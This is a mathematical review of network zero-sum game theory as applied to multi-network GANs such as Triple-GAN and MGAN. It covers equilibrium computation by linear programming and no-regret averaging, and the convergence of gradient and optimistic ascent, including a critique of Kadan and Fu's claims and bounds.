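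The basic Wasserstein GAN is zero-sum. Its theory requires that the discriminator's score never change faster than the distance between samples. A common way to encourage this is a gradient penalty, which in its usual form changes the discriminator's payoff to

$$\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert - 1)^2\big],$$

where *x̂* is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one. The generator's loss contains no such term. The penalty depends on both networks, because the generated samples help to decide where the discriminator's slope gets measured, so the link's total does not split. Paying the penalty to the generator would make the total zero, but it would also reward the generator for moving its samples to places where the slope is wrong, and that is a different game. Kadan and Fu themselves name this design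 as a successful one that is not zero-sum.

A penalty that depends on only one player doesn't stop a game from being network zero-sum, because we can add the same amount to a neighbour's payoff. Weight decay, which Donahue and colleagues use, is one such penalty, since it depends only on the size of each network's own weights. The squared terms in Kadan and Fu's test game with curved payoffs work in the same way. A gradient penalty measured only at real samples would also depend on only one player.

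### A generator that works against the classifier

The other three designs contain a classifier *C* that trains at least partly on generated samples, with loss *L*(*G*, *C*) on those samples. Training the classifier always lowers *L*. How the generator's training affects *L* depends on the design, and determines the kind of link between the two networks.

Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, wanted extra training images for a traffic-sign classifier, in particular images that it would find hard. Their generator minimises

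$$\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_g,y_g))] - \lambda L(G,C),$$

where *x*_g is a generated image and *y*_g its label. The classifier and the discriminator never interact, so the graph is a path from discriminator to generator to classifier. The generator trains on the original loss instead of the non-saturating one, which makes its link with the discriminator zero-sum in practice as well as on paper.

On the other link, the generator earns λ*L* and the classifier earns −*L*, so their payoffs sum to zero only if λ = 1. But multiplying the classifier's whole payoff by λ makes the link zero-sum without changing the classifier's best responses. Under gradient ascent, this amounts to giving the classifier a different step size. Kadan and Fu's theorems assume the same step size for every player, so they apply to this design only if the classifier's steps are scaled by λ.

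The scaling also depends on how the networks are trained. The classifier's batches mix real images, images from the initial generator, and images from the current generator. Only the current generator's images create a link, and the other images reduce their weight. If the current generator's images made up a third of each batch, the right factor would be 3λ. The weight λ also changes during training, so strictly speaking the game does too. The formula as printed gives values of λ between −0.9 and −0.8, which would make the generator help the classifier. A factor is probably misplaced, since the text describes a weight that grows so that the generator can keep producing difficult samples. If the constant 0.1 multiplies the whole expression, λ rises from 0 to 0.1 and passes 0.09 after about 30% of training, and the game hardly changes after that.

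This design is one two-player game, with the generator on one side and the discriminator and classifier on the other, although *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics* (Christofferson and Yanez, 2022) describes it as two two-player games joined at the generator. In the paper's simplified version, a central player controls a number θ and two outer players control φ and ψ. Apart from a term in θ alone, the central player's payoff is θφ + θψ, and the outer players' payoffs are −θφ and −θψ. This is a linear network zero-sum game. The outer players always receive the same gradient, so if they follow the same update rule, φ − ψ never changes. Consistent with this, Christofferson and Yanez observed that the players' path stayed within a plane.

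### A generator that ignores the classifier

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, wanted to train a classifier and a generator when only a few images have labels. Their discriminator judges pairs of an image and a label, which come from three places: the labelled data (*p*), real images that the classifier has labelled (*p*_c), and images that the generator has made for a given label (*p*_g). The objective of this Triple-GAN starts from

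$$U = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D(x,y)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_c}[\log(1-D(x,y))] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[\log(1-D(x,y))].$$

The discriminator maximises *U*, and the classifier and generator minimise it. The game is again a star with the discriminator at the centre. The average over *p*_c gives a zero-sum link between the discriminator and the classifier, and the average over *p*_g gives one between the discriminator and the generator. The average over real pairs depends only on the discriminator, so we can include it in either link.

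An equilibrium of *U* only requires that *p*_c and *p*_g average to the data distribution, so each could be wrong if their errors cancel. Li and colleagues therefore add the classifier's ordinary loss on labelled data, and prove that both distributions must then match the data. They also add losses that encourage confident or consistent predictions on unlabelled images. All these added losses depend only on the classifier, so they can be added to the discriminator's payoff and the game remains a network zero-sum game. The generator trains on the original loss here too.

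Triple-GAN's pseudo-discriminative loss trains the classifier on generated images as if they were real labelled ones. This adds *L*(*G*, *C*) to the classifier's loss with a weight of 0.1 or 0.03, but the generator's update ignores the term. The sum of their losses on the link between them does not split into a function of *G* plus a function of *C*, and the link is neither zero-sum nor a coordination edge. The link also turns the star into a triangle, so the reduction to two camps fails. Christofferson and Yanez describe Triple-GAN's generator and classifier as not interacting, which overlooks this loss.

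Li and colleagues switch the loss on only after 200 or 300 passes through the data, when the generated images have become meaningful, so the link is absent early in training. An extended version of the work, *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019), includes the loss in the objective that the classifier and generator jointly minimise. That would make the link a coordination edge, but the training algorithm still applies the loss to the classifier only.

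The link between discriminator and classifier also departs from zero-sum, but by less. Labelled images are so few that the discriminator might memorise them, so Li and colleagues also show it some images that the classifier has labelled, as if they were real examples. This adds a term to the discriminator's payoff that also depends on the classifier, and nothing in the classifier's payoff offsets it. They accept the resulting bias, arguing that the classifier soon becomes accurate.

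Neither change removes the desired equilibrium. The pseudo-discriminative loss is lowest for the classifier when *p*_c matches *p*_g, as it already does at this equilibrium. If *p*_c equals the data distribution, classifier-labelled pairs are as good as real ones. But the payoffs no longer sum to zero, so that property can't be used to guarantee that gradient steps will reach the equilibrium.

### Generators that help the classifier

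Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *MGAN*, trained several generators at once to prevent mode collapse. A classifier guesses which generator made each sample, and *C*ₖ(*x*) is the probability it gives to generator *k*. The discriminator maximises the following objective, and the generators and the classifier minimise it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_{G_k}[\log(1-D(x))] - \beta\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_{G_k}[\log C_k(x)].$$

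Here π*ₖ* is the share of samples that come from generator *k*, and β is a weight. The discriminator and the classifier each share an edge with every generator, and there are no other edges. The models for natural images have ten generators, which makes 12 players and 20 edges. The ten edges with the discriminator are zero-sum. On the other ten, the generator and the classifier both gain when log *C*ₖ rises, so these are coordination edges. Rescaling cannot make these edges zero-sum as it did in the three-player GAN, because the factor would have to be negative.

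These coordination edges are meant to make the generators cover different parts of the data. If the discriminator and the classifier both respond optimally, the generators minimise twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their combined output and the data, minus β times the divergence among their individual outputs. They therefore do better if those outputs differ.

Any objective that some networks minimise and one maximises defines a zero-sum game between the discriminator and a coalition of the others, which is why MGAN might look like a zero-sum network. In BiGAN, the coalition's members have no links with each other, so it makes no difference whether we treat them as one player or two. MGAN's coalition has ten internal links. Its payoff is not jointly concave in the generators and the classifier, and its members can get stuck at a point where none of them gains by moving alone, although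 all would gain by moving together. In general, mixing coordination links with zero-sum ones can make equilibria as hard to find as in arbitrary games. Kadan and Fu describe MGAN as an ensemble of generators and do not mention its classifier. Without the classifier, the objective would be a star of zero-sum links.

In training, Hoang and colleagues depart further from the objective by using the non-saturating loss for the generators, which leaves no zero-sum links. The weight β on the coordination term in the generators' loss ranges from 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to 1 on the more varied STL-10, so the term's influence differs a lot between experiments.

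The networks also share most of their weights. The discriminator and classifier share every layer except the last, and the generators share every layer except the first. In a game, each player controls its own strategy, but here a training step that improves the classifier also changes the discriminator. In effect there are two players, each controlling one block of weights. Hoang and colleagues report that the model learned slowly and ended up worse when the discriminator and classifier did not share weights, so one could not easily drop weight sharing to recover the graph.

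### How far the claim holds

Kadan and Fu are right about the adversarial part of all four objectives. It splits into terms that each involve the discriminator and one network that supplies its samples, and each of these pairwise interactions is zero-sum. Not all GAN objectives split this way. In SquidGAN, which Christofferson and Yanez propose, the discriminator evaluates a generated image together with the classifier's label for it, so that term involves three networks.

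But "all" is too strong, because MGAN's objective does not define a network zero-sum game, and under the losses used in training, only the three-player GAN is still one. Kadan and Fu also suggest that their results help explain why GANs with more than two networks have trained successfully. For BiGAN and MGAN, the explanation would have to hold for games in which no link is exactly zero-sum.

| Design | Graph | Links that fit | Terms that do not |
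|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN and ALI | Star: discriminator linked to encoder and generator | Both, in the published objective | Non-saturating loss on both links |
| Three-player GAN | Path: discriminator, generator, classifier | Both, after rescaling the classifier's payoff | None while λ is constant and positive |
| Triple-GAN | Star: discriminator linked to classifier and generator, with a later link between those two | Both links of the star, in the 2017 objective | Pseudo-discriminative loss, which only the classifier minimises; classifier-labelled pairs shown as real |
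| MGAN | Discriminator and classifier each linked to every generator | Links with the discriminator, in the published objective | Classification term (coordination edges); non-saturating loss; shared weights |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | One link: discriminator and generator | The link without the penalty | Gradient penalty, which only the discriminator pays |

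## Computing an equilibrium by linear programming or by averaging

One way to measure how far a strategy profile is from equilibrium is to let each player in turn switch to its best reply while the others stay put, and add up what the players would gain. For a profile *y*, this total gain is

$$\text{gain}(y) = \sum_i \Big(\max_{x_i}\, p_i(x_i,y_{-i}) - p_i(y)\Big).$$

A player's gain from switching to a best reply is never negative, because the player can always keep its current strategy. So the total gain is zero exactly when *y* is a Nash equilibrium. In a network zero-sum game the payoffs *p*ᵢ(*y*) add up to zero, so the total gain equals the sum of the best-reply payoffs. To find an equilibrium, we minimise that sum.

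### A linear program for finite actions

Suppose each player has finitely many actions and may randomise. Cai and colleagues introduce one number *w*ᵢ per player and solve

$$\min_{y,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i \ge p_i(s,y_{-i})\ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every action } s,$$

where each *y*ᵢ is a probability distribution over player *i*'s actions. Some single action is always a best reply, so the constraints force *w*ᵢ to be at least player *i*'s best-reply payoff, and minimising pushes it down to exactly that. The lowest possible sum for a given *y* is therefore the total gain at *y*. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the optimum is zero, and the optimal profiles *y* are exactly the Nash equilibria.

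The program is linear for two reasons. First, the network structure makes *p*ᵢ(*s*, *y*₋ᵢ) a sum with one term per neighbour, each linear in that neighbour's probabilities. If a payoff depended on two neighbours jointly, it would contain products of their probabilities. Second, the players' payoffs sum to zero, so we don't have to subtract them from the objective, which would also introduce products of probabilities. With 30 players and two actions each, the program has only 90 variables and 60 payoff constraints.

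Cai and colleagues also use linear programming duality to prove, without Nash's theorem, that the optimum is zero. The swap identity gives a short version of that argument. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the sum of *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *y*₋ᵢ) over players, so that the program computes the minimum over *y* of the maximum over *x* of *g*. By von Neumann's theorem, we can exchange the minimum and the maximum. Since *g*(*x*, *y*) = −*g*(*y*, *x*), the exchanged expression is the negative of the original, so the optimum equals its own negative and must be zero.

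The security game with one evader and two inspectors is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose inspector A has two exits and inspector B has three. Subtracting 1 from the evader's payoff makes the game zero-sum, and the evader's payoff is then minus the probability of capture. Let *e* be the probability that the evader uses one of A's exits.

- A's best reply is to watch the more popular of its two exits, so *w*_A is at least *e*/2.
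- In the same way, *w*_B is at least (1 − *e*)/3.
- B watches at least one of its three exits with probability 1/3 or less. The evader can leave there, so *w*_E is at least −1/3.

The sum is then at least *e*/2 + (1 − *e*)/3 − 1/3 = *e*/6, so it can be zero only if *e* = 0. The evader therefore uses only B's exits, each with probability 1/3, and B watches each of them with probability 1/3. Inspector A never catches anyone but must watch each of its exits at least a third of the time, because otherwise the evader would switch to one of them.

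| Profile | *w*_E | *w*_A | *w*_B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses evenly among their exits | −1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/15 |
| Equilibrium | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so a profile halfway between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. That is why every shared bias was an equilibrium in the cycle of matching-pennies games.

### Averages of no-regret play with concave payoffs

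When players choose from a continuum of strategies and payoffs are curved, the program would need infinitely many constraints. The problem is still convex, however. By the swap identity, the sum of best-reply payoffs at *y* is

$$\max_x \sum_i p_i(x_i,y_{-i}) = \max_x\Big(-\sum_i p_i(y_i,x_{-i})\Big).$$

Each *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) is concave in *y*ᵢ, so the expression in brackets is convex in *y*. The total gain is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex in the profile.

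Players can approach an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly and learning from past play. Kadan and Fu state in their Proposition 1 that, in a concave network zero-sum game with closed and bounded strategy sets, the profile of time-average strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium if every player's regret per step shrinks to zero.

To prove this, suppose the players have played *x*¹, …, *x*ᵀ. Write *x̄* for the average profile, and

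$$r_i(T) = \max_{x_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[p_i(x_i,x_{-i}^t)-p_i(x^t)\big]$$

for player *i*'s regret. For any profile *x*,

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i p_i(x_i,\bar x_{-i}) &= -\sum_i p_i(\bar x_i,x_{-i})\\
&\le -\frac1T\sum_t\sum_i p_i(x_i^t,x_{-i})\\
&= \frac1T\sum_t\sum_i p_i(x_i,x_{-i}^t)\\
&= \frac1T\sum_i\sum_t\big[p_i(x_i,x_{-i}^t)-p_i(x^t)\big]\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_i r_i(T).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the swap identity. The second uses concavity: a player's payoff from its average strategy is at least the average of its payoffs from the strategies it played. The third applies the swap identity again, once for each step. The last line subtracts the players' actual payoffs, which add up to zero at every step, and then uses the definition of regret. Now choose each *x*ᵢ to be the best reply to *x̄*. The left-hand side becomes the total gain at *x̄*, and so

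$$\text{gain}(\bar x) \le \frac1T\sum_i r_i(T).$$

We need the swap identity because regret uses payoffs against what the neighbours played at each step, while the total gain uses payoffs against their average strategies, and concavity in a player's own strategy does not relate the two. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so it is convex in the opponent's strategy. In a network where only the total payoff is zero, a single player's payoff need not be convex in its neighbours' strategies, but the sum in the first line is.

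If the payoffs are continuous, the bound shows that the average comes arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. But if there are many equilibria, the average could keep moving among them.

### How many steps this takes

A good learning algorithm keeps regret below a constant times √*T*, and no algorithm can improve on that order if an adversary chooses the payoffs. If *r*ᵢ(*T*) ≤ *c*ᵢ√*T*, the total gain at the average is at most (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ)/√*T*. To push it below ε, it is enough to take

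$$T \ge \left(\frac{c_1+\dots+c_n}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

steps, so ten times the accuracy costs a hundred times as many steps.

In one such algorithm, each player adds up all the gradients it has seen, multiplies the sum by a step size, and plays the point of its strategy set closest to the result. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) gives a regret bound of *Ld*√(2*T*) for this rule, where *L* is the greatest length of a gradient and *d* is the greatest distance between two strategies. In the security game, *d* is √2 for every player, and *L* is √2 for the evader and 1 for each inspector. The three bounds add up to about 6.83√*T*, so the total gain is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after about 466,000 steps.

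This count is pessimistic because the players all learn by a gradual rule, rather than acting as adversaries who choose the worst possible payoffs at every step. *Optimistic multiplicative weights* uses this in games with finitely many actions. Each player gives an action a probability proportional to the exponential of η times the total payoff that the action would have earned so far, counting the latest step twice. A player's regret then grows only with the changes in its payoffs from one step to the next, which come from changes in its neighbours' strategies. The regret bound also has a negative term whose size grows with the changes in the player's own strategy. When we add the bounds over all players, these negative terms outweigh the terms from neighbours' changes if η is at most 1/(2(*n* − 1)) and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

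Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, use this to show that the total gain at the average is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T}\sum_i \ln d_i,$$

where *d*ᵢ is the number of actions of player *i*. For the security game with η = 1/4 this is 13.6/*T*, so 1,361 steps guarantee a total gain below 0.01. They also point out that for finite actions the total gain at the average is exactly equal to the summed regrets divided by *T*, and they convert such averages into strategies that the players actually use, though only for linear payoffs.

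None of these bounds covers gradient ascent with a fixed step when strategies are unlimited. Kadan and Fu tested this in a linear game with three players, and saw the average iterate converge while the last iterate diverged. In a long enough run the average would have diverged too. In a linear game each step adds η*Hx*ᵗ to the profile, so after *T* steps

$$H\bar x = \frac{x^T-x^0}{\eta T}.$$

The gradient at the average shrinks like 1/*T* as long as the players stay within a bounded region. Under gradient ascent, their distance from equilibrium grows exponentially, which eventually outweighs the division by *T*, so the average moves away too. In matching pennies with unlimited biases and η = 0.1, the average is 0.06 from equilibrium after 63 steps. After 1,000 steps it is about 1.45 away, and the players are about 145 away. Kadan and Fu used a smaller step of 0.003, which delays this growth.

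### Why correlated play adds nothing

Without the network structure, no-regret play leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. For example, suppose the two friends who disagree about football and the theatre follow a coin that both can see, going to football on heads and the theatre on tails. Each earns 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3. A friend who ignored the coin and always went to their favourite event would meet the other only half the time and earn 2.5 on average, so neither wants to opt out.

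Such an arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over whole action profiles such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the draw. But it does not give the friends a Nash equilibrium. If each tossed a private coin instead, they would earn 1.5 each, and either could raise their own payoff to 2.5 by always going to their favourite event.

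In a zero-sum polymatrix game, this cannot happen. Let *x̂*ᵢ be the distribution of player *i*'s action in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let *w*ᵢ be the player's expected payoff under the joint draw. Suppose player *i* commits to some action *s*. Its payoff is a sum over links, and each term depends on only one neighbour's action, so correlation between the neighbours' actions does not affect its expected payoff, which is *p*ᵢ(*s*, *x̂*₋ᵢ). Since no player gains by committing to an action, *w*ᵢ is at least *p*ᵢ(*s*, *x̂*₋ᵢ) for every *s*. These are the constraints of the linear program, and the *w*ᵢ add up to zero. Hence *x̂* and *w* are an optimal solution, and *x̂* is a Nash equilibrium. Every player also earns the same expected payoff from the joint draw as it would if all players drew their actions independently from *x̂*.

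The example with the friends escapes this argument because, once the passive third player makes it zero-sum, it is no longer a network game.

If every player's regret per step is close to zero, the distribution of action profiles in past play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. For finite actions, the collapse of coarse correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria is therefore the same fact as the convergence of average play to a Nash equilibrium. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, extend the collapse to a class of games whose state changes during play.

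### Mixtures of networks

Kadan and Fu do not use averages because they take a network's strategy to be its weights. But the proof only needs payoffs that are concave in whatever the players average, which could instead be probabilities over networks. If each side of a GAN picks a network at random from a probability distribution, its expected payoff is linear in those probabilities, whatever the networks compute. The average of the strategies from *T* steps is then a mixture of *T* networks, and we produce an image by picking one of the past generators at random and running it.

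Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked how many networks such a mixture needs. An infinite number is enough by von Neumann's theorem, but they prove that if the generators can concentrate their samples near any chosen point, on the order of *p* log(*p*/ε)/ε² networks are enough against discriminators with *p* parameters. No discriminator can then gain more than ε over one that outputs 1/2 everywhere. They also combine the mixture into a single generator with one extra layer and roughly *p*² parameters. Since *p* is often in the millions, neither construction is practical.

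In experiments with a method they called MIX+GAN, Arora and colleagues used five generators and five discriminators, about as many as fitted into a graphics card's memory, and learned the probability of each. If the probabilities are fixed, this is a network zero-sum game with a link between every generator and every discriminator. They measured the results on CIFAR-10 by Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises distinct and varied objects in the images. The mixture scored 7.72, against 7.16 for a single pair of networks and 7.34 for a single pair with five times as many parameters, so the extra parameters alone do not account for the improvement. But the theorem guarantees only that a good mixture exists. Training still adjusts the networks' weights, and the payoffs are not concave in those weights.

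Grnarova and colleagues came closer to the procedure in Proposition 1. In their *Chekhov GAN*, each network responds to the whole history of its opponent, and the output is an even mixture of all past networks. They prove that this mixture's distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√*T* if the discriminator has a single layer, however complicated the generator is. With one layer, the objective is concave in the discriminator's weights, so the discriminator can use the rule that adds up gradients. The generator's problem has no such structure, so the generator chooses the weights that do best against all past discriminators together. This works because the discriminator moves by at most *d*/√(2*T*) per step, so the weights that did best against past discriminators are nearly best against the next one.

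This proof requires concavity on only one side, a weaker assumption than Kadan and Fu's. But the generator must solve a neural network training problem to its global optimum at every step, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

In their version for deep networks, Grnarova and colleagues trained against a short queue of past opponents. They tested it on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. A standard GAN produced 629 of these on average, compared with 743 for a queue of five past networks and 795 for a queue of ten. Training against past opponents seems to reduce mode collapse. However, they generated all these images with only the newest generator, so the result is about the last iterate, and the theorem about mixtures does not explain it.

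### Moving averages of weights

Despite Kadan and Fu's objection, many GANs average their weights. According to Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, the practice began with ProGAN, whose developers did not lower the learning rate during training. The weights kept fluctuating and left visible flaws in the images, so the developers produced images with a running average of the generator's weights instead. BigGAN, the StyleGAN family and most other leading GANs since then have done the same. The practice has also spread to applied work. *EMBER-2* (2025), which uses a GAN to predict the distribution of ordinary matter in the universe from that of dark matter, reports its results for the averaged model.

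After every step, the program updates the average by

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta,$$

where θ is the generator's current weights and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.9999, which Yazıcı and colleagues used by default, the average mostly reflects the last 10,000 steps or so. They also tried the even average of the classical theorem, and found that it made results worse over long runs, because networks from early and late in training are too different. They had to start it late.

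An exponential average does not reach the equilibrium even in matching pennies. Yazıcı and colleagues analysed a continuous-time version of the game in which the players' strategies circle the equilibrium once every 2π units of time. If the weight on old strategies is multiplied by β = 0.999 per unit of time, the average also circles the equilibrium, at about a thousandth of the radius. A larger β makes the circle smaller, but no β below 1 removes it.

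They then considered general training rules in which each step depends only on the current weights, including rules for payoffs that are not concave. Close to an equilibrium, the moving average is stable exactly when the training is stable. It can therefore smooth out an oscillation, but it cannot stabilize training that spirals away from the equilibrium. Because it gives little weight to early iterates, it is best understood as a smoothed last iterate.

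In all these designs the average has no influence on training. Nowinowski and Krawiec changed this by penalising the generator when its image differs from the one the averaged generator makes from the same noise. At an equilibrium where the weights have settled, the two generators are identical and the penalty is zero. For the Dirac GAN in continuous time, they prove that a penalty of any positive weight makes training near the equilibrium spiral into it instead of cycling endlessly.

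Their experiments used Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, on a dataset of human faces. The penalty lowered the distance from 3.90 to 3.15 for the ProjectedGAN architecture and raised it from 2.17 to 2.27 for StyleNAT. At each step the penalty depends only on the generator's own weights, so it would not stop the payoffs from summing to zero. But the penalty changes whenever the averaged generator does, so the networks are no longer playing one fixed game, and neither Proposition 1 nor the linear program applies.

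## Linear payoffs: why gradient ascent spirals out and optimistic ascent spirals in

Averaging the weights of networks comes with no guarantee, so for GANs it matters where the last iterate goes on its own. The simplest setting for this question is a linear game with unlimited strategies. The players' gradients together are then *Hx*, where *H* is the interaction matrix, and one step of gradient ascent multiplies the whole strategy profile by a fixed matrix:

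$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta Hx^t = (I+\eta H)\,x^t.$$

### Each gradient step leaves the circle along its tangent

Let *v* be the displacement of the profile from the nearest equilibrium. The gradient is *Hv*, because *H* maps every equilibrium to zero. Since *H* is antisymmetric, *v*ᵀ*Hv* = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to *v*. Players who moved continuously would stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium. A step of finite size instead goes straight ahead along the tangent and lands further out. By Pythagoras,

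$$\lVert v+\eta Hv\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert Hv\rVert^2.$$

The step is also perpendicular to the set of equilibria, so the nearest equilibrium stays the same.

The eigenvalues of *H* determine how much further out. They are all imaginary, and their sizes are the frequencies of the two-player games into which Xue and Bailey's rotation splits the network. Write ω for the smallest nonzero frequency and ρ for the largest. The length of *Hv* is at least ω times the length of *v*, which gives Theorem 1 of Kadan and Fu. If the players start at a distance of at least *R* from the set *X*\* of equilibria, then

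$$d(x^t,X^*)^2 \ \ge\ (1+\eta^2\omega^2)^t\,R^2.$$

Kadan and Fu prove this using eigenvalues. An eigenvalue *i*θ of *H* becomes the eigenvalue 1 + *i*ηθ of *I* + η*H*, whose modulus is √(1 + η²θ²). This is greater than 1 unless θ = 0, and the directions with θ = 0 are those along the equilibria.

In the three-player example the only nonzero frequency is √3, so the bound holds with equality. With η = 0.1, the squared distance to the line of equilibria grows by exactly 3% a step. It is 2 at the starting point (1, 1, 0) and 2.06 after one step, at (1.1, 0.9, −0.2). After 100 steps it has grown about 19-fold.

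A smaller step slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Changing the step size over time doesn't help if all players use the same one, because each step still multiplies the squared distance by at least 1 + η²ω², whatever the size or sign of η. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) gives a method that converges for two players. One player takes a step of size *h* forwards while the other takes one backwards, and then they swap. In matching pennies with unlimited biases, each single step can move the players away from equilibrium, but every pair of steps multiplies both biases by 1 − *h*². With *h* = 0.1, each pair reduces the biases by 1%.

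Shugart and Altschuler prove that any such schedule needs steps that vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. The schedule also needs two opposing sides, so it works on a network that splits into two groups with no links inside either group, because that network is equivalent to a two-player game. They argue that it does not extend to monotone games in general, which lack two sides to treat differently.

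### Using the next gradient instead of the current one

Gradient ascent goes wrong because players use the gradient at the point they are leaving. Suppose they could use the gradient at the point where they arrive:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta Hx^{t+1}.$$

Solving for the new profile turns each factor 1 + *i*ηθ into 1/(1 − *i*ηθ), so every step divides the squared distance by at least 1 + η²ω². This *implicit* step converges for every step size, but no player can carry it out alone, because it depends on the other players' next strategies.

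Two practical rules approximate it. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point, so it needs two gradients per step. With *s* = ηθ, each step multiplies the squared size of a component with frequency θ by 1 − *s*² + *s*⁴, which is below 1 when *s* is below 1.

Optimistic gradient ascent (OGA) needs only one. Each player assumes that its gradient will change by as much in the next step as it did in the last one, so its guess for the next gradient is the current gradient plus the latest change. This is twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

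$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + 2\eta\nabla_{x_i}p_i(x^t) - \eta\nabla_{x_i}p_i(x^{t-1}).$$

In a linear game, a component with frequency θ then follows the rule *z*ᵗ⁺¹ = (1 + 2*is*)*z*ᵗ − *is* *z*ᵗ⁻¹. Trying *z*ᵗ = λᵗ gives a quadratic equation,

$$\lambda^2-(1+2is)\lambda+is=0,\qquad \lambda=\tfrac12\left(1+2is\pm\sqrt{1-4s^2}\right).$$

This is the equation that Kadan and Fu take from earlier work on two-player games, written for an imaginary eigenvalue. If *s* is at most 1/2, the square root is real, and

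$$|\lambda|^2=\tfrac12\left(1\pm\sqrt{1-4s^2}\right).$$

Both values are below 1 whenever *s* is positive, so the component shrinks. The root with the plus sign is larger and sets the pace, and it is closest to 1 for the smallest frequency. Kadan and Fu choose the step η = 1/(2ρ), which makes *s* equal to 1/2 for the highest frequency and ω/(2ρ) for the lowest. Their Theorem 2 states that, if *x*⁰ and *x*¹ are both within distance *r* of the equilibria,

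$$d(x^{t+1},X^*)^2\ \le\ \left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-(\omega/\rho)^2}\right)^t r^2.$$

The theorem allows games with many equilibria. Kadan and Fu point out that Azizian and colleagues assumed an invertible *H* when they proved exponential convergence for linear games. That assumption would exclude the three-player example, because *H* is never invertible in a linear network game with an odd number of coordinates.

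### The rate is right but the printed bound is not

The three-player example is a good test because ω = ρ = √3. The step size is 1/(2√3), about 0.289, and Theorem 2 promises that the squared distance halves at every step. We can solve the recursion exactly. At *s* = 1/2, the quadratic has the double root (1 + *i*)/2, so the solutions have the form (*a* + *bt*)λᵗ. If *x*⁰ = *x*¹, this becomes (1 − *it*)λᵗ times the starting value, and the squared distance at step *t* is

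$$\frac{1+t^2}{2^t}$$

times its value at the start.

| Step | Squared distance | Bound in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0020 |

The distance first rises, then falls. At step *t* it is (1 + *t*²)/2 times the printed bound, so it exceeds the bound from the second step onwards. The exponential rate is still correct, since the powers of two soon outweigh the factor *t*².

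The error comes from a general proposition about repeated multiplication by a matrix. Kadan and Fu state that if a matrix is diagonalisable, each step multiplies the distance to its fixed points by at most the largest eigenvalue modulus below 1. This is true if the eigenvectors are perpendicular, but otherwise the bound needs a constant factor. For example, the matrix with rows (1/2, 10) and (0, 1/4) is diagonalisable and has eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/4, but it sends the vector (0, 1), of length 1, to (10, 1/4). Theorem 1 avoids this problem because the eigenvectors of *I* + η*H* are perpendicular.

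Theorem 2 also assumes that *H* is diagonalisable, which Kadan and Fu defend as a mild condition. This adds no restriction, because every antisymmetric matrix is diagonalisable. The OGA matrix, which acts on the current and previous profiles together, is the one that must be diagonalisable. At η = 1/(2ρ) it never is, because the highest frequency always produces the double root. In any linear game with a nonzero *H*, starting along the fastest component therefore makes the squared distance at step 2 equal to 1.25 times its initial value, while the printed bound is never above 1.

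To repair the bound, it is enough to multiply it by a constant that depends on the game when ω is below ρ, or by a factor of order *t*² when they are equal. In *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Yu (2019) correctly state the underlying fact that the largest eigenvalue modulus gives the rate that the iterates approach in the long run.

### How large a step optimistic ascent tolerates

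Zhang and Yu also worked out exactly when OGA converges in two-player linear games. Their conditions carry over to networks, because the rotation that splits a network into two-player games does not affect an update in which all players move at once with the same step size. For OGA in its usual form, the conditions reduce to

$$\eta < \frac{1}{\sqrt3\,\rho}.$$

This is only about 15% above the step size in Theorem 2. In the three-player example, the limit is 1/3. At η = 0.35, the squared distance eventually grows by about 15% per step, much faster than under gradient ascent with η = 0.1.

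The number of steps depends on the ratio κ = ρ/ω. For large κ, each step at η = 1/(2ρ) shortens the distance by a fraction of about 1/(8κ²). According to Zhang and Yu, the best step size achieves about 1/(6κ²), which saves a quarter of the steps. If κ = 100, reducing the distance tenfold takes roughly 184,000 steps with the step size in Theorem 2. So convergence, though exponential, can be very slow when some players barely influence each other and others interact strongly.

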